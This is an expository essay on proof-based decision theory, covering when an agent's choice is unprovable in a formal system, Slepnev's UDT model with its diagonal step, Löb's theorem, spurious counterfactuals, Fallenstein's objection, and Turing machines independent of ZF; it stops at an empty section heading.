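# Can an agent make itself opaque to a proof system, and would that make it free?

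## What it means for an agent to be opaque to a proof system

A claim about what a computer program does is a mathematical claim, which may or may not be provable. Proof-based decision theory studies agents that are programs with access to their own source code and that choose by looking for proofs about what would follow from each available action. The theorems that limit what mathematicians can prove from fixed axioms also limit what anyone can prove about such an agent, so a programmer can design one whose choice a given proof system never proves. Vladimir Nesov, who helped to develop the theory, asked in a comment on Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) whether an agent could decide to make its own choice unprovable in this way, and whether doing so would formalise free will.

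Slepnev's post, which tries to make updateless decision theory (UDT) mathematically exact, gives an example using Newcomb's problem. A program can take only the second of two boxes (action 1) or both (action 2). The first box holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the program takes action 1, and nothing otherwise. A proof system, S, has the full source code of the program and its world. From the world's code alone, S proves that action 1 would yield 1,000,000 and action 2 would yield 1,000. But S never proves which action the program takes, because a rule in the program's code, the diagonal step, makes it take any action that S proves it will not take. The program applies this rule using a provability oracle, an imagined device that correctly determines in one step whether S proves a given statement. Nothing here is random, and a person who reads the post can work out that the program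 takes action 1.

### Proof systems and their limits

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, where a machine could check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of such steps, and a theorem is the last statement in a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of a few basic facts about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. A program could list all of PA's theorems by going through every finite sequence of formulas and keeping the ones that pass the check. Suber points out in *Gödel's Proof* that a test for proofs is different from a test for theorems, and that systems this powerful usually lack the second. The list doesn't provide one, because a statement that hasn't appeared yet may still appear later.

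PA is about numbers. It can prove things about programs only because Kurt Gödel found a way to give every formula and every proof a code number, which turns mechanical facts about symbols, such as "this program returns 1", into facts of arithmetic.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if all its theorems are true. A sound system is always consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. The difference is easy to miss. Slepnev first wrote that a certain proof would make S inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. If S proves that the agent does not take an action and the agent then takes it, S has a false theorem, which makes it unsound but not necessarily inconsistent.

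The halting problem is to write a program that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether that program ever stops on that input. No such program exists. Suppose one did, called H. We could then write a second program, D, that takes a program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own code. D runs forever if H's output is yes and stops if it is no. When D is run on its own code, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not make any particular program unpredictable, and for a great many programs the answer is obvious. It also explains why the oracle in Slepnev's example has to be imaginary. A sound S of PA's strength proves "this program stops" exactly when the program stops, so a device that could always determine whether S proves a statement would solve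 the halting problem.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its own language (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011), a University of North Carolina (UNC) course handout, gives a short argument for the case where S is sound. Suppose a program P searches through the theorems of S and stops if and only if it finds the theorem "P never stops". If P stopped, S would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do. So P never stops, and therefore never finds that theorem. This means "P never stops" is true, but S does not prove it. S does not prove the negation either, because the negation is false. Gödel's own proof assumed somewhat more than consistency, but J. Barkley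 Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. The arithmetic requirement also matters, because a theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete.

By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system S of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, written Con(S). This is because S can itself carry out the argument for the first theorem (Detlefsen 1998, *Gödel's theorems*). If the program P stopped, S would prove "P never stops", but S could also prove "P stops" by following the run to its end, so S would be inconsistent. S can prove all of this, so it proves "if S is consistent, P never stops". If S also proved Con(S), it would prove "P never stops", which a consistent S does not. The theorem also shows that if PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but unsound. The axiom is false, but it creates no contradiction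 because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem limits what a system S can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Ideally, S would prove "if S proves X, then X is true" for every statement X. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that this fails when X is "0 = 1", because the sentence then amounts to "S is consistent", which S cannot prove. Löb's theorem states that S proves "if S proves X, then X" only when S already proves X. Suppose S proves that conditional but does not prove X. Then S with "not X" added as an axiom is consistent. This enlarged system proves "not X" and so, by the conditional, proves "S does not prove X". But that statement is equivalent to the consistency of the enlarged system, so the system would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem forbids.

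Löb's theorem has practical consequences for a self-modelling agent, one that has its own source code and can reason about what the code does. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a simple agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and searches for proofs about the result of each choice. Given a long enough search, it takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would bring it nothing. The proof is valid because a statement of the form "if I did X, then Y" is true whenever the agent does not do X. Such a statement is called a spurious counterfactual. The problem arises from what the agent can prove about its own choice, which is the practical reason people wanted agents whose choices a proof system could not prove.

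### The definition of opacity

An agent is opaque to a proof system S when, for every action open to it, S proves neither that the agent takes the action nor that it does not. It is transparent to S when S proves which action it takes. An agent with three possible actions is neither opaque nor transparent if S rules out one of them but does not settle which of the other two it takes. No agent is opaque to an inconsistent system, because such a system proves everything.

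Opacity can also be defined in terms of consistency, because S fails to prove "the agent does not take action 1" exactly when "the agent takes action 1" can be added to S as an axiom without producing a contradiction. So if an agent is opaque to S, the statement that it takes any one of its possible actions is consistent with S, even if it never takes that action. Nesov saw the appeal of this for decision theory, because S can then be used to derive coherent consequences for every action. Without opacity, the consequences derived for actions the agent doesn't take would be nonsense.

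Randomness is one of several familiar ideas that resemble opacity but differ from it. If an agent tosses a coin to choose its action, its code doesn't determine the action, so there is no fact about which action it takes to prove until the result of the toss is given. The code of Slepnev's agent fully determines its action, and the agent would do the same thing on every run, but he wrote that "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach". People also use randomness against spurious counterfactuals, which doesn't require any facts about the agent to be unprovable. *Embedded Agency* describes a strategy called epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability so that it can learn what each action leads to over many similar games.

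A program can be very hard to compute and still be transparent to PA. Suppose an ordinary program runs for a billion years on a fixed input and then returns 1. The step-by-step record of its run can be turned into a proof in PA that it returns 1. The UNC handout relies on the same fact when it assumes that a system can prove every true statement that a machine halts, "just by simulating" the machine. So no ordinary program that eventually acts on a fixed input can be opaque to the whole of S. Full opacity requires something like the imaginary oracle, or a program like P, which never finishes and counts as opaque if we treat stopping and running forever as its two actions. An ordinary program that does finish can escape only a proof search that stops at some limit.

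An agent's opacity to a proof system doesn't depend on how hard its program is for people to follow. A million lines of tangled code may be too complicated for anyone to understand and still have a short run that can be traced in PA. Slepnev's agent has only three steps, yet there is no proof in PA of which action it will take.

Finally, an agent can be opaque to S while the consequences of its actions are not. In that case, S does not prove "the agent takes action 1", but it does prove "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 1,000,000". Slepnev's agent needs proofs of this second kind because it chooses an action by comparing the payoffs that S proves. An agent can also be transparent while its payoff is opaque. For example, a program that always takes action 1 is transparent to PA, but if its world pays 1,000 when PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, PA cannot prove what the payoff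 is.

An agent can only be opaque relative to a particular proof system, so a claim that it is opaque is incomplete unless it names the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel corrects the popular reading of the first incompleteness theorem, that some truths cannot be proved at all, by pointing out that any statement one system leaves unproved is trivially a theorem of another system that has it as an axiom. So for any agent that does act, some true system proves what it does.

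A less trivial case is the reader of Slepnev's post, who knows that the agent takes action 1 even though S cannot prove it. The reader is using a stronger system, which consists of S and the assumption that S is sound. Slepnev's argument uses that assumption to show that S proves no misleading payoffs, and he confirmed to a commenter that S itself cannot prove this step. A programmer could write a new agent whose diagonal step uses the stronger system, and that agent would be opaque to the stronger system if that system is also sound. A reader who trusts the stronger system could then work out the new agent's action, and the process could be repeated with still stronger systems.

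The UNC handout draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of ascent, suggesting that humans can get outside any fixed system and so seem not to reason within one. That doesn't follow, because a human steps outside S by assuming that S is sound, and a machine given the same assumption would prove the same thing.

### What accounts of free will ask for

Philosophers mostly treat free will as the kind of control that makes an action "up to" the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common and compatible readings of that phrase. One is that the agent could have done something else, a condition called alternative possibilities and usually pictured as a forking path. The other, called sourcehood, is that the action originates in the agent and not merely in what shaped the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates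 sourcehood by contrasting a choice to pick up a cup of coffee, which a person produces, with her heartbeat, which merely happens to her. Timpe's *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* sorts theories by which of the two conditions they put first.

Both conditions come in stronger and weaker versions. "She could have done otherwise" may mean only that she would have done otherwise had she chosen to, or it may mean that she could have done so with everything up to that moment exactly the same. Sourcehood may require that nothing outside the agent was sufficient for the action, or it may require less. On an influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, control depends on responsiveness to reasons. The process that produced the action must be able to recognise reasons, and in at least some possible case where there is a good enough reason to act differently, it must lead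 the agent to do so.

The main positions on free will divide over determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) hold that it cannot, but that people do have free will, so some of their choices are not determined. Sceptics doubt that people have free will at all. In *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom describe scepticism as a family of views that take seriously the possibility that humans lack the control over their actions needed to deserve praise or blame just for what they did.

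That last definition ties free will to moral responsibility, as many recent authors do. Some of them use "compatibilism" for a thesis about responsibility alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* rightly treats free will and moral responsibility as separate questions. Harry Frankfurt, for example, held in 1971 that free will requires the ability to do otherwise but moral responsibility does not.

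## An agent that takes any action it is proved not to take

Spurious counterfactuals can mislead any agent that chooses by comparing the payoffs it can prove. Once S proves that an agent does not take a ten-dollar bill, S also proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing", "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million", and every other statement of the same form. The agent may then act on whichever one it finds first.

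### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

This can happen to an agent that makes no mistakes and reasons in a sound system. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the derivation for an agent that reasons in PA. The world pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten, and the agent has the source code of both itself and the world. For each bill it looks for a proof of some statement "if I take this bill, I get u dollars". It keeps the first such statement it finds for each bill, then takes the bill with the higher u. Suppose that the agent tries a payoff of 5 first for the five and a payoff of 0 first for the ten, and that PA can prove this about the agent's code. The argument then goes like this:

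1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the five.
2. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take the ten, and so it proves that taking the ten would bring 0.
3. The agent finds that statement before any other statement about the ten. It compares 0 with 5 and takes the five.
4. PA can itself carry out this reasoning, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the five, then the agent takes the five".
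5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the five.

PA is sound, so the agent really does take the five. The argument depends on the order of the search. If PA could complete it regardless of that order, PA could also prove in the same way that the agent takes the ten, and would be inconsistent.

An obvious repair is to have the agent ignore spurious counterfactuals, but nobody had a definition that separated them from genuine ones. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling "if P, then Q" silly when its shortest proof refutes P or proves Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. An agent that passed the test in one system might fail it in another that proved the same theorems.

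### Slepnev's agent and Newcomb's problem

Nesov's repair ensures that S contains no spurious proofs, rather than trying to recognise them. His rule, which he had worked out by April 2011, was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev later posted a thought experiment about oracles, and Nesov pointed out that applying the rule to it gave a much neater result. Slepnev wrote up the model in December 2011, crediting the basic idea to both of them.

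The agent, A, has its own source code, the source code of its world, U, and a provability oracle for S. It follows three steps:

1. If S proves, for some action a, that A does not take a, then take a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A takes a, then U pays u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the diagonal step, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, traces it to the argument that no program solves the halting problem. The agent applies that argument to its own proof system. The instruction to give up in step 2 covers worlds that Slepnev regards as unfair, such as one that rewards a program for having a certain algorithm rather than for what it does.

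Newcomb's problem is the usual test for agents of this kind. A very reliable predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. Someone who counts only the physical effects of the choice will recommend taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and the first box always adds 1,000. But agents who take both find the second box empty. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that such reasoning ignores logical connections between causally unconnected events. For example, two runs of the same deterministic program must give the same result, even if neither affects the other.

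Slepnev turns the predictor into code. The world program U runs A once to decide what goes into the second box, then again to determine which boxes the agent takes. His first lemma is that S proves the correct payoff for each action. If we replace A's output with 1 throughout U's code, the second box holds 1,000,000 and the agent takes only that box, so U pays 1,000,000. If we replace it with 2, the second box is empty and the agent takes both, so U pays 1,000. The only fact about A that these proofs use is that both runs give the same output.

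That isn't enough, because S might also prove other payoffs. Nesov describes a contrived inference system that lists "action 1 pays 0" and "action 2 pays 1,000" first. An agent without the diagonal step would read these and take both boxes, which would make the statement about action 1 true.

Slepnev's second lemma is that S proves only correct payoffs. Suppose S proved that action 1 pays 42. S also proves that action 1 pays 1,000,000, and U cannot pay both amounts, so S would prove that A does not take action 1. The oracle would detect this in step 1, and A would take action 1. S would then have proved something false. Since S is sound, it does not prove that action 1 pays 42.

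The same reasoning shows that a sound S never proves "A does not take a" for any action a. It also never proves that A takes action 1, because S could then prove that A does not take action 2. So A is opaque to S, and the diagonal step never triggers. The code still needs the step, because without it the soundness of S would not rule out a proof of "A does not take action 1". Since A finds no such proof, it goes on to step 2, finds that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000, and takes action 1.

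The diagonal step also blocks the argument that led the other agent to take the five-dollar bill. If S proved that the agent takes the five, S would also prove that it does not take the ten, and the agent would then take the ten. So S no longer proves "if S proves that the agent takes the five, then the agent takes the five", and Löb's theorem cannot be applied.

One reader of Slepnev's post asked why he needed any of this, since a program that always returns 1 also wins. Slepnev answered that the same code for A works in many different worlds. Another reader proposed dropping the diagonal step and having the agent choose the best action among those that S does not rule out. Nesov objected that if S proved which action this agent takes, that action would be the only one left, and the agent would take it however bad it was. He called this fatalist decision-making, because the agent would be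 finding out what it does under the laws of nature instead of working out what to do.

### Why determinism is "just" out of reach

Slepnev's claim that the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach" follows from the second incompleteness theorem. If an ordinary program could compute the whole world, S could prove the agent's action by tracing the program's execution. It would then prove every spurious counterfactual about the other actions, such as Slepnev's example that choosing differently would have made Santa appear.

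S cannot follow the run of A in this way. To get past step 1, S would have to prove that it has no proof of "A does not take action 1". An inconsistent system proves everything, so if S proved that it had no proof of some statement, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent S cannot do. A somewhat stronger system can prove which action A takes, which is why Slepnev could write "just".

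Slepnev treats the model as a definition of the best choice relative to S. If S proves an action optimal, A always takes it. The definition makes sense even though the world is deterministic and A is part of it.

### Models of S as possible worlds

A model of S is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms of S are true. The ordinary natural numbers are the intended model of PA, but PA also has models that contain these numbers and extra objects beyond them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, S proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model of S. So if S does not prove that A avoids an action, A takes that action in at least one model of S.

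This gives another way to describe step 2. S proves "if A takes action 2, then U pays 1,000" exactly when U pays 1,000 in every model where A takes action 2. The models therefore serve as the possible worlds found in many philosophical accounts of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The diagonal step guarantees that, for every action, there is at least one model in which A takes it.

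A's code determines its output, so it is mathematically impossible for A to take action 2, yet A does take it in some models of S. Benja Fallenstein calls these models "impossible possible worlds" in *Third-person counterfactuals*.

### Fallenstein's objection

Fallenstein's objection begins with how A could take action 2 in one of these models. A has the same code there as among the ordinary numbers, so if the diagonal step does not fire, A compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes action 1. A can therefore take action 2 only in a model where the diagonal step fires, which means that "S proves that A does not take action 2" is true in that model.

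This is possible because "S proves X" means, in arithmetic, that some number codes a proof of X. No ordinary number codes a proof that A does not take action 2, but in some models one of the extra objects meets the arithmetical definition of such a code, even though it doesn't correspond to any finite list of steps.

This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends only on what A does. Fallenstein constructed a world where the payoff also depends on what S proves about the agent. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless S proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. Action 1 is the better choice, because a sound S never proves that an agent avoids an action it takes. A program with the single instruction "take action 1" gets 10.

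A takes action 2 and gets 5. In every model where A takes action 1, it does so because of the diagonal step, which makes A take any action that S proves it does not take. In those models, S proves that A does not take action 1, so the payoff is 0. S therefore proves "if A takes action 1, U pays 0", and A prefers the 5.

That explanation leaves open the possibility of a model in which A takes action 1 for the ordinary reason, that step 2 found a payoff for it higher than 5. Fallenstein rules this out with Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement "if A takes action 1, then S proves that it does not". Suppose S proves C. Then S proves that action 1 has a payoff of 0, because that is the payoff whenever S proves that A avoids it. With 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, A would never choose action 1 in step 3. It could take action 1 only if the diagonal step fired, or if S also proved some other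 payoff for action 1. In either case S proves that A does not take action 1, so C is true. S can carry out this argument, so it proves "if S proves C, then C", and by Löb's theorem it proves C. If A took action 1, then by C, S would have proved something false. So A takes action 2. Fallenstein gave the proof for a later version of the agent that has no explicit diagonal step, but it works for Slepnev's agent too.

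An agent that loses money in an artificial world hasn't necessarily chosen badly. For any program, we can write a world that pays only agents that act differently from that program. The program would lose there whichever action it took. In the world that pays 10, 5 or 0, by contrast, the agent would have done better by taking the other action.

The agent also has no way to detect the problem. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes that an action leads to a payoff when S proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff" and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. If no payoff meets these conditions for an action, the definition assigns it none. This happens, for example, when the agent reasons in PA and its world pays according to whether PA is consistent. But in Fallenstein's world the definition assigns exactly one payoff to each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action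 2. Although the diagonal step has removed every proof that the agent avoids an action, the payoff for action 1 is still wrong.

A predictor that reasons in S, and pays less for an action it has ruled out, would create this kind of world, so the example is less contrived than it may seem. The proof requires the agent and the payoff rule to use the same system. An agent that reasons in a stronger system might avoid this problem, but we could then define a new world whose payoff rule uses the stronger system.

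### Two agents that check in a different order

Slepnev's post does not specify which action A should check first in step 1. A March 2013 post on LessWrong, where Slepnev had published his model, argued that the order matters a great deal when two agents meet, although it seems irrelevant because no check ever succeeds if S is sound.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Slepnev's proof carries over to this game when the players are identical copies of A. S proves that the copies act alike, so each compares joint cooperation with joint defection and cooperates.

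Now suppose two agents, Dee and Cee, differ only in their first check. Dee checks whether S proves that she does not defect, and Cee checks whether S proves that he does not cooperate. Each would cooperate with an exact copy, but when they play each other, Dee gives up at step 2.

The explanation is again a strange model, one in which "S is inconsistent" is true. S has such a model because it cannot prove its own consistency. In that model S proves everything and every check succeeds, so each agent takes the action it checks first. Dee defects and gets 5, while Cee cooperates and gets 0. Anything S proves must hold in every model, including this one, so the only payoff S could prove is 5 for defection by Dee and 0 for cooperation by Cee.

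If S proved that Dee gets 5 by defecting, she would defect, since 5 is the highest payoff in the game. Because S is sound, she would then get 5, which requires Cee to cooperate. But Cee can expect at most 0 from cooperating, so he doesn't choose it. S therefore doesn't prove any payoff for defection by Dee, and she has nothing to compare.

A single model in which S is inconsistent thus limits what any agent of this design can prove about the first action it checks. Slepnev replied that he had claimed the result only for identical agents. That is true, but the design still fails after a change nobody would expect to matter. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead used provability logic to build agents that can cooperate without having the same source code and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

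### Spurious proofs by an indirect route

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that the diagonal step doesn't block spurious proofs that rely on something correlated with the action. It describes an agent that pictures a number immediately before choosing it and at no other time. We might use brain scans to prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. We could also prove that if it chose 10, it would picture 10. Choosing 10 would then lead to a contradiction, so we could prove that choosing 10 pays any amount we like. In a second version, a perfect predictor's forecast replaces the mental picture.

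This argument fails against Slepnev's agent. If S proved all the facts about what the agent pictures, it would also prove that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle detects every proof in S, even an indirect one, so the agent would then choose 10. A sound S therefore can't prove all of those facts. The example does cause trouble for an agent that looks only for direct proofs about its own choice.

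The post also calls the rule "a hack", because it blocks one kind of contradiction without defining what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. That complaint is harder to answer, since the agent in Fallenstein's example avoids the contradiction and still gets the wrong payoff.

### Versions without the rule

Benson-Tilsen also disliked the rule because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". Yet the main result of *UDT with Known Search Order* suggests that an agent with an oracle needs a very similar rule. The paper studies agents that have no diagonal step and try possible payoffs in a known order. If PA proved that such an agent avoids an action, it would also prove that the action yields each possible payoff, and the agent would record whichever payoff it tried first. Trying 0 first for the ten-dollar bill was therefore enough to make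 the agent take the five.

Benson-Tilsen proves that trying the highest conceivable payoff first, for every action, is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result in every world of this type. This search order has the same effect as the diagonal step. Suppose PA proved that an agent with this strategy avoids some action. The agent would then find a proof that the action brings the highest conceivable payoff. It would take that action, or another that PA falsely proves would bring the same payoff, and either way PA would have proved something false.

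Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that works on this principle. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it looks for an action that PA proves to lead to that outcome. It takes the first such action it finds, or a default action if it finds none. Suppose PA proved that this agent avoids action a. PA would then prove that a leads to the best outcome, so the search would end in the first round. The agent could not take a, because PA is sound and would have proved a falsehood. It would therefore take some other action that PA proves to lead to the best outcome, and by soundness that action really would lead to it. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA rules out none of its actions and every payoff the agent finds is genuine.

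An agent of this kind can choose well without being opaque. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, posted under the name cousin_it, restated such agents in provability logic, which has a symbol for "PA proves that". Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* applies the method to a world that gives 10 for one action and 5 for the other. The agent first asks the oracle whether PA proves that the better action gives 10. PA does prove this, directly from the world's code, so the agent takes that action and gets 10. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA also proves which action the agent takes.

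Suppose we reverse the order, so that the agent first looks for a proof that the worse action pays 10. PA proves this only if it proves that the agent does not take the worse action, and in that case the agent takes it. The agent therefore takes the worse action exactly when PA is inconsistent, and PA can prove this equivalence. PA is in fact consistent, so the agent finds no such proof, takes the better action and gets 10 as before. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove which action the agent takes. Two agents can therefore get the same payoff and differ only in which proof they look for first, yet one is transparent to PA and the other is opaque.

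Provability logic also offers a way to predict these agents mechanically. The agent's code refers to its own action only inside statements of the form "PA proves that...", and a theorem of provability logic guarantees that such a circular definition has a solution. Fallenstein thought, without being certain, that an ordinary program could find the solution and determine whether it is true. If so, an ordinary program could work out what the agent does, even though the agent uses an oracle that no ordinary program could replace.

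Searching from the best outcome down works only when the agent is judging its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a program that always takes an action called Low, which is worth 1, though it could take Med, worth 2, or High, worth 3. PA proves that the program does not take Med, so it also proves that if the program takes Med, it gets 3. If the search checks Med before High, it picks Med as the program's best option.

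*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a general guarantee for agents that do judge their own actions. It covers worlds where the payoff provably depends only on which action the agent takes. In those worlds, the agent that searches from the best outcome down does at least as well as any rival that provability logic can describe, as long as its proof system is strong enough to prove what the rival does and what payoff the rival gets. According to a comment under the post, Fallenstein verified that the result should also hold for the version with the diagonal step. Her own world, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, probably falls outside the guarantee because its payoffs depend on what PA can prove about the agent.

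All these agents still need the oracle. Soares and Fallenstein consider this acceptable because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical algorithm.

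## An ordinary program that stays ahead of a limited proof search

The agents that were opaque to S in Newcomb's problem used a provability oracle, which nobody can build. An ordinary program has no oracle, and if it ever acts, PA proves what it does.

### Why PA proves the result of every finished run

In arithmetic, "this program returns 1" means that some number codes a record of the program's memory at every step of a run that returns 1. If the program does return 1, such a number exists, and PA can prove that the starting state is right, that each later state follows from the one before, and that the last state returns 1. These are calculations with particular numbers, like checking a sum, so the proof doesn't require induction. PA also proves that the program has only one run, and so that it does not return 2.

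There is no such guarantee for "this program never stops", which means that no number codes a finished run. PA can prove many such statements by a general argument, for example when the program is a loop with no exit. But a proof in PA can't cover infinitely many numbers one at a time.

A proof that traces a program's run is longer than the run. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* pointed out that each line of the proof has to include the program's memory, which may grow with every step. If the program writes one new symbol per step, recording a run of a million steps takes about half a trillion symbols. The commenter still expected the proof's length to grow only as some fixed power of the number of steps.

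A programmer can't make an agent opaque just by making it slow, because the shortest proof of what a program does may be much shorter than its execution trace. No computer would last long enough to finish a program that counts to 10^100 and then returns 1, but PA can prove in a few lines that the count ends and the program returns 1.

An ordinary program can therefore either run forever and be opaque to all of S, or be opaque only to proofs below a certain length and then act.

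### A program that presses a button if it finds a contradiction

Consider a program that goes through the proofs of S one by one and presses a button if it finds a proof of "0 = 1". If S is consistent, there is no such proof and the program never presses the button. But S cannot prove "the program never presses the button", because that statement is equivalent to Con(S). If S is also sound, it doesn't prove that the program presses the button either, because that is false. So the program is opaque to S if we treat pressing and never pressing as its two actions.

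Consistency alone would not be enough here. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that a program searching PA for a contradiction will press the button. It proves the same about a program that searches this enlarged system, because any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in the enlarged system.

The program P described earlier, which stops if it finds a proof that it never stops, is opaque for a similar reason. According to bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, the more complicated the formula such a machine looks for, the more elementary the theorem needed to show that the design works. The button program looks for a proof of the simple formula "0 = 1", but showing that it works requires the second incompleteness theorem. P looks for a proof of a more complicated formula, a statement about P itself, and a few lines of reasoning are enough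 to show that it works.

People have built programs of this kind as Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A Turing machine has a fixed number of states, and a rule for each combination of state and symbol determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smallest known machines for which Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard axiom system for mathematics that is much stronger than PA, can't prove whether they halt. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described one with 7,910 states in May 2016. Andrew J. Wade reached 432 in August 2025, and Vladimir Reshetnikov reached 215 in October 2026. A machine with 215 states and two symbols needs only 430 rules.

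The construction is intricate enough that mistakes are a concern. In written answers that Ligocki and House gave about the machines down to 432 states, Ligocki warned of possible minor bugs and knew of nobody who had looked into formally verifying any of those machines. The 215-state machine, however, comes with a formalisation in Rocq, a program that checks proofs.

A single machine can be opaque to several systems. Wade's machine looks for a contradiction in ZF without the axiom of regularity. Matthew House explained that any contradiction in full ZF, or in ZF with the axiom of choice, can be translated into one in this smaller system. So the machine halts if any of these systems is inconsistent. If they are consistent, none of them can prove that it runs forever. Machines that are opaque to ZF are also opaque to PA, and the 215-state machine is smaller than the 372-state one that House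 built for PA in February 2026.

Very small machines can't be opaque to ZF. Mathematicians have proved the longest possible run of any five-state machine that halts when started on a blank tape. ZF can prove that any five-state machine that runs longer than that never halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the smallest machine size at which ZF can't determine the longest run is between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20, and at most 10 for PA.

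The button program is an ordinary program and is opaque to the whole of S, but an agent that has to choose between two boxes can't use its method. S proves that the program hasn't pressed the button after 1,000 steps, after a million steps, and after any other specific number of steps, but it can't prove the general statement that the program never will. If we add the instruction "if there is no contradiction, take action 1", the program never reaches it, because it never finishes the search. If we instead make it stop searching after a million steps and then take action 1, S can trace the whole run and prove what it does.

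### The finite diagonal step

An agent doesn't need to be opaque forever to avoid spurious counterfactuals. Nesov pointed out in March 2012 that it is enough for the agent not to prove what it will do before it decides. His finite diagonal step replaces the oracle with a proof search that stops after N steps. If the search finds a prediction of the agent's own action, the agent does something else. Otherwise, it looks for the payoffs of its actions and chooses the best one.

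In Newcomb's problem, the useful proofs are those of "action 1 pays 1,000,000" and "action 2 pays 1,000". They don't depend on how the agent works, so a programmer can write them down in advance and measure their lengths. Call the length of the longer one L. An agent that searches all proofs up to length L, in order of length, will find both. But it might first find a proof of a spurious payoff, such as "action 1 pays 0".

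The diagonal step has to cover proofs longer than L, the limit on the search for payoff proofs. Suppose L is 1,000 symbols and S has a 900-symbol proof of "action 1 pays 0". Combined with the genuine proof that action 1 pays 1,000,000, this proves that the agent does not take action 1, because the world cannot pay both amounts. The combined proof could be about 1,900 symbols long, plus a few lines to join the parts. A diagonal step that stopped at 1,000 symbols could miss it, and the agent would then act on the false payoff.

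So the search has to cover proofs slightly longer than 2L. Any spurious payoff with a proof no longer than L would then produce a proof of "the agent does not take this action" that is short enough for the agent to find. As in the oracle version, if S is sound, no such spurious proof exists, so the first payoffs the agent finds are the genuine ones.

Doubling the maximum proof length makes the search take enormously longer. Suppose proofs use an alphabet of ten symbols, joining two proofs takes five extra symbols, and a computer can check a billion billion strings per second. The table compares how long it takes to check every string up to length L with how long the diagonal step takes.

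| L, in symbols | Time to search up to L | Length the diagonal step covers | Time for the diagonal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | under a microsecond | 15 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | under a microsecond | 25 | about 4 months |
| 15 | about a thousandth of a second | 35 | about 3.5 billion years |
| 20 | under 2 minutes | 45 | about 35 billion billion years |

These figures make the method look more practical than it is, because real alphabets are larger and a real proof about a program would need far more than 20 symbols. A better search would skip strings that break the rules of the system, but the number of valid proofs also grows exponentially with their length. The finite diagonal step therefore removes the need for an oracle in principle, but it requires more computation than any computer could perform.

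A commenter called endoself raised a different problem. The number N is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could lengthen proofs about the agent and thereby increase L. Nesov replied that L doesn't depend on N in his example, but accepted that it could in others. Writing out a number with a hundred digits adds only about a hundred symbols to a proof. But the method fails if the useful proofs have to trace the agent's search step by step. Those proofs would be longer than the search, and the search has to cover proofs more than twice as long as them, so no value of N would work.

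### Predictors with more computing power

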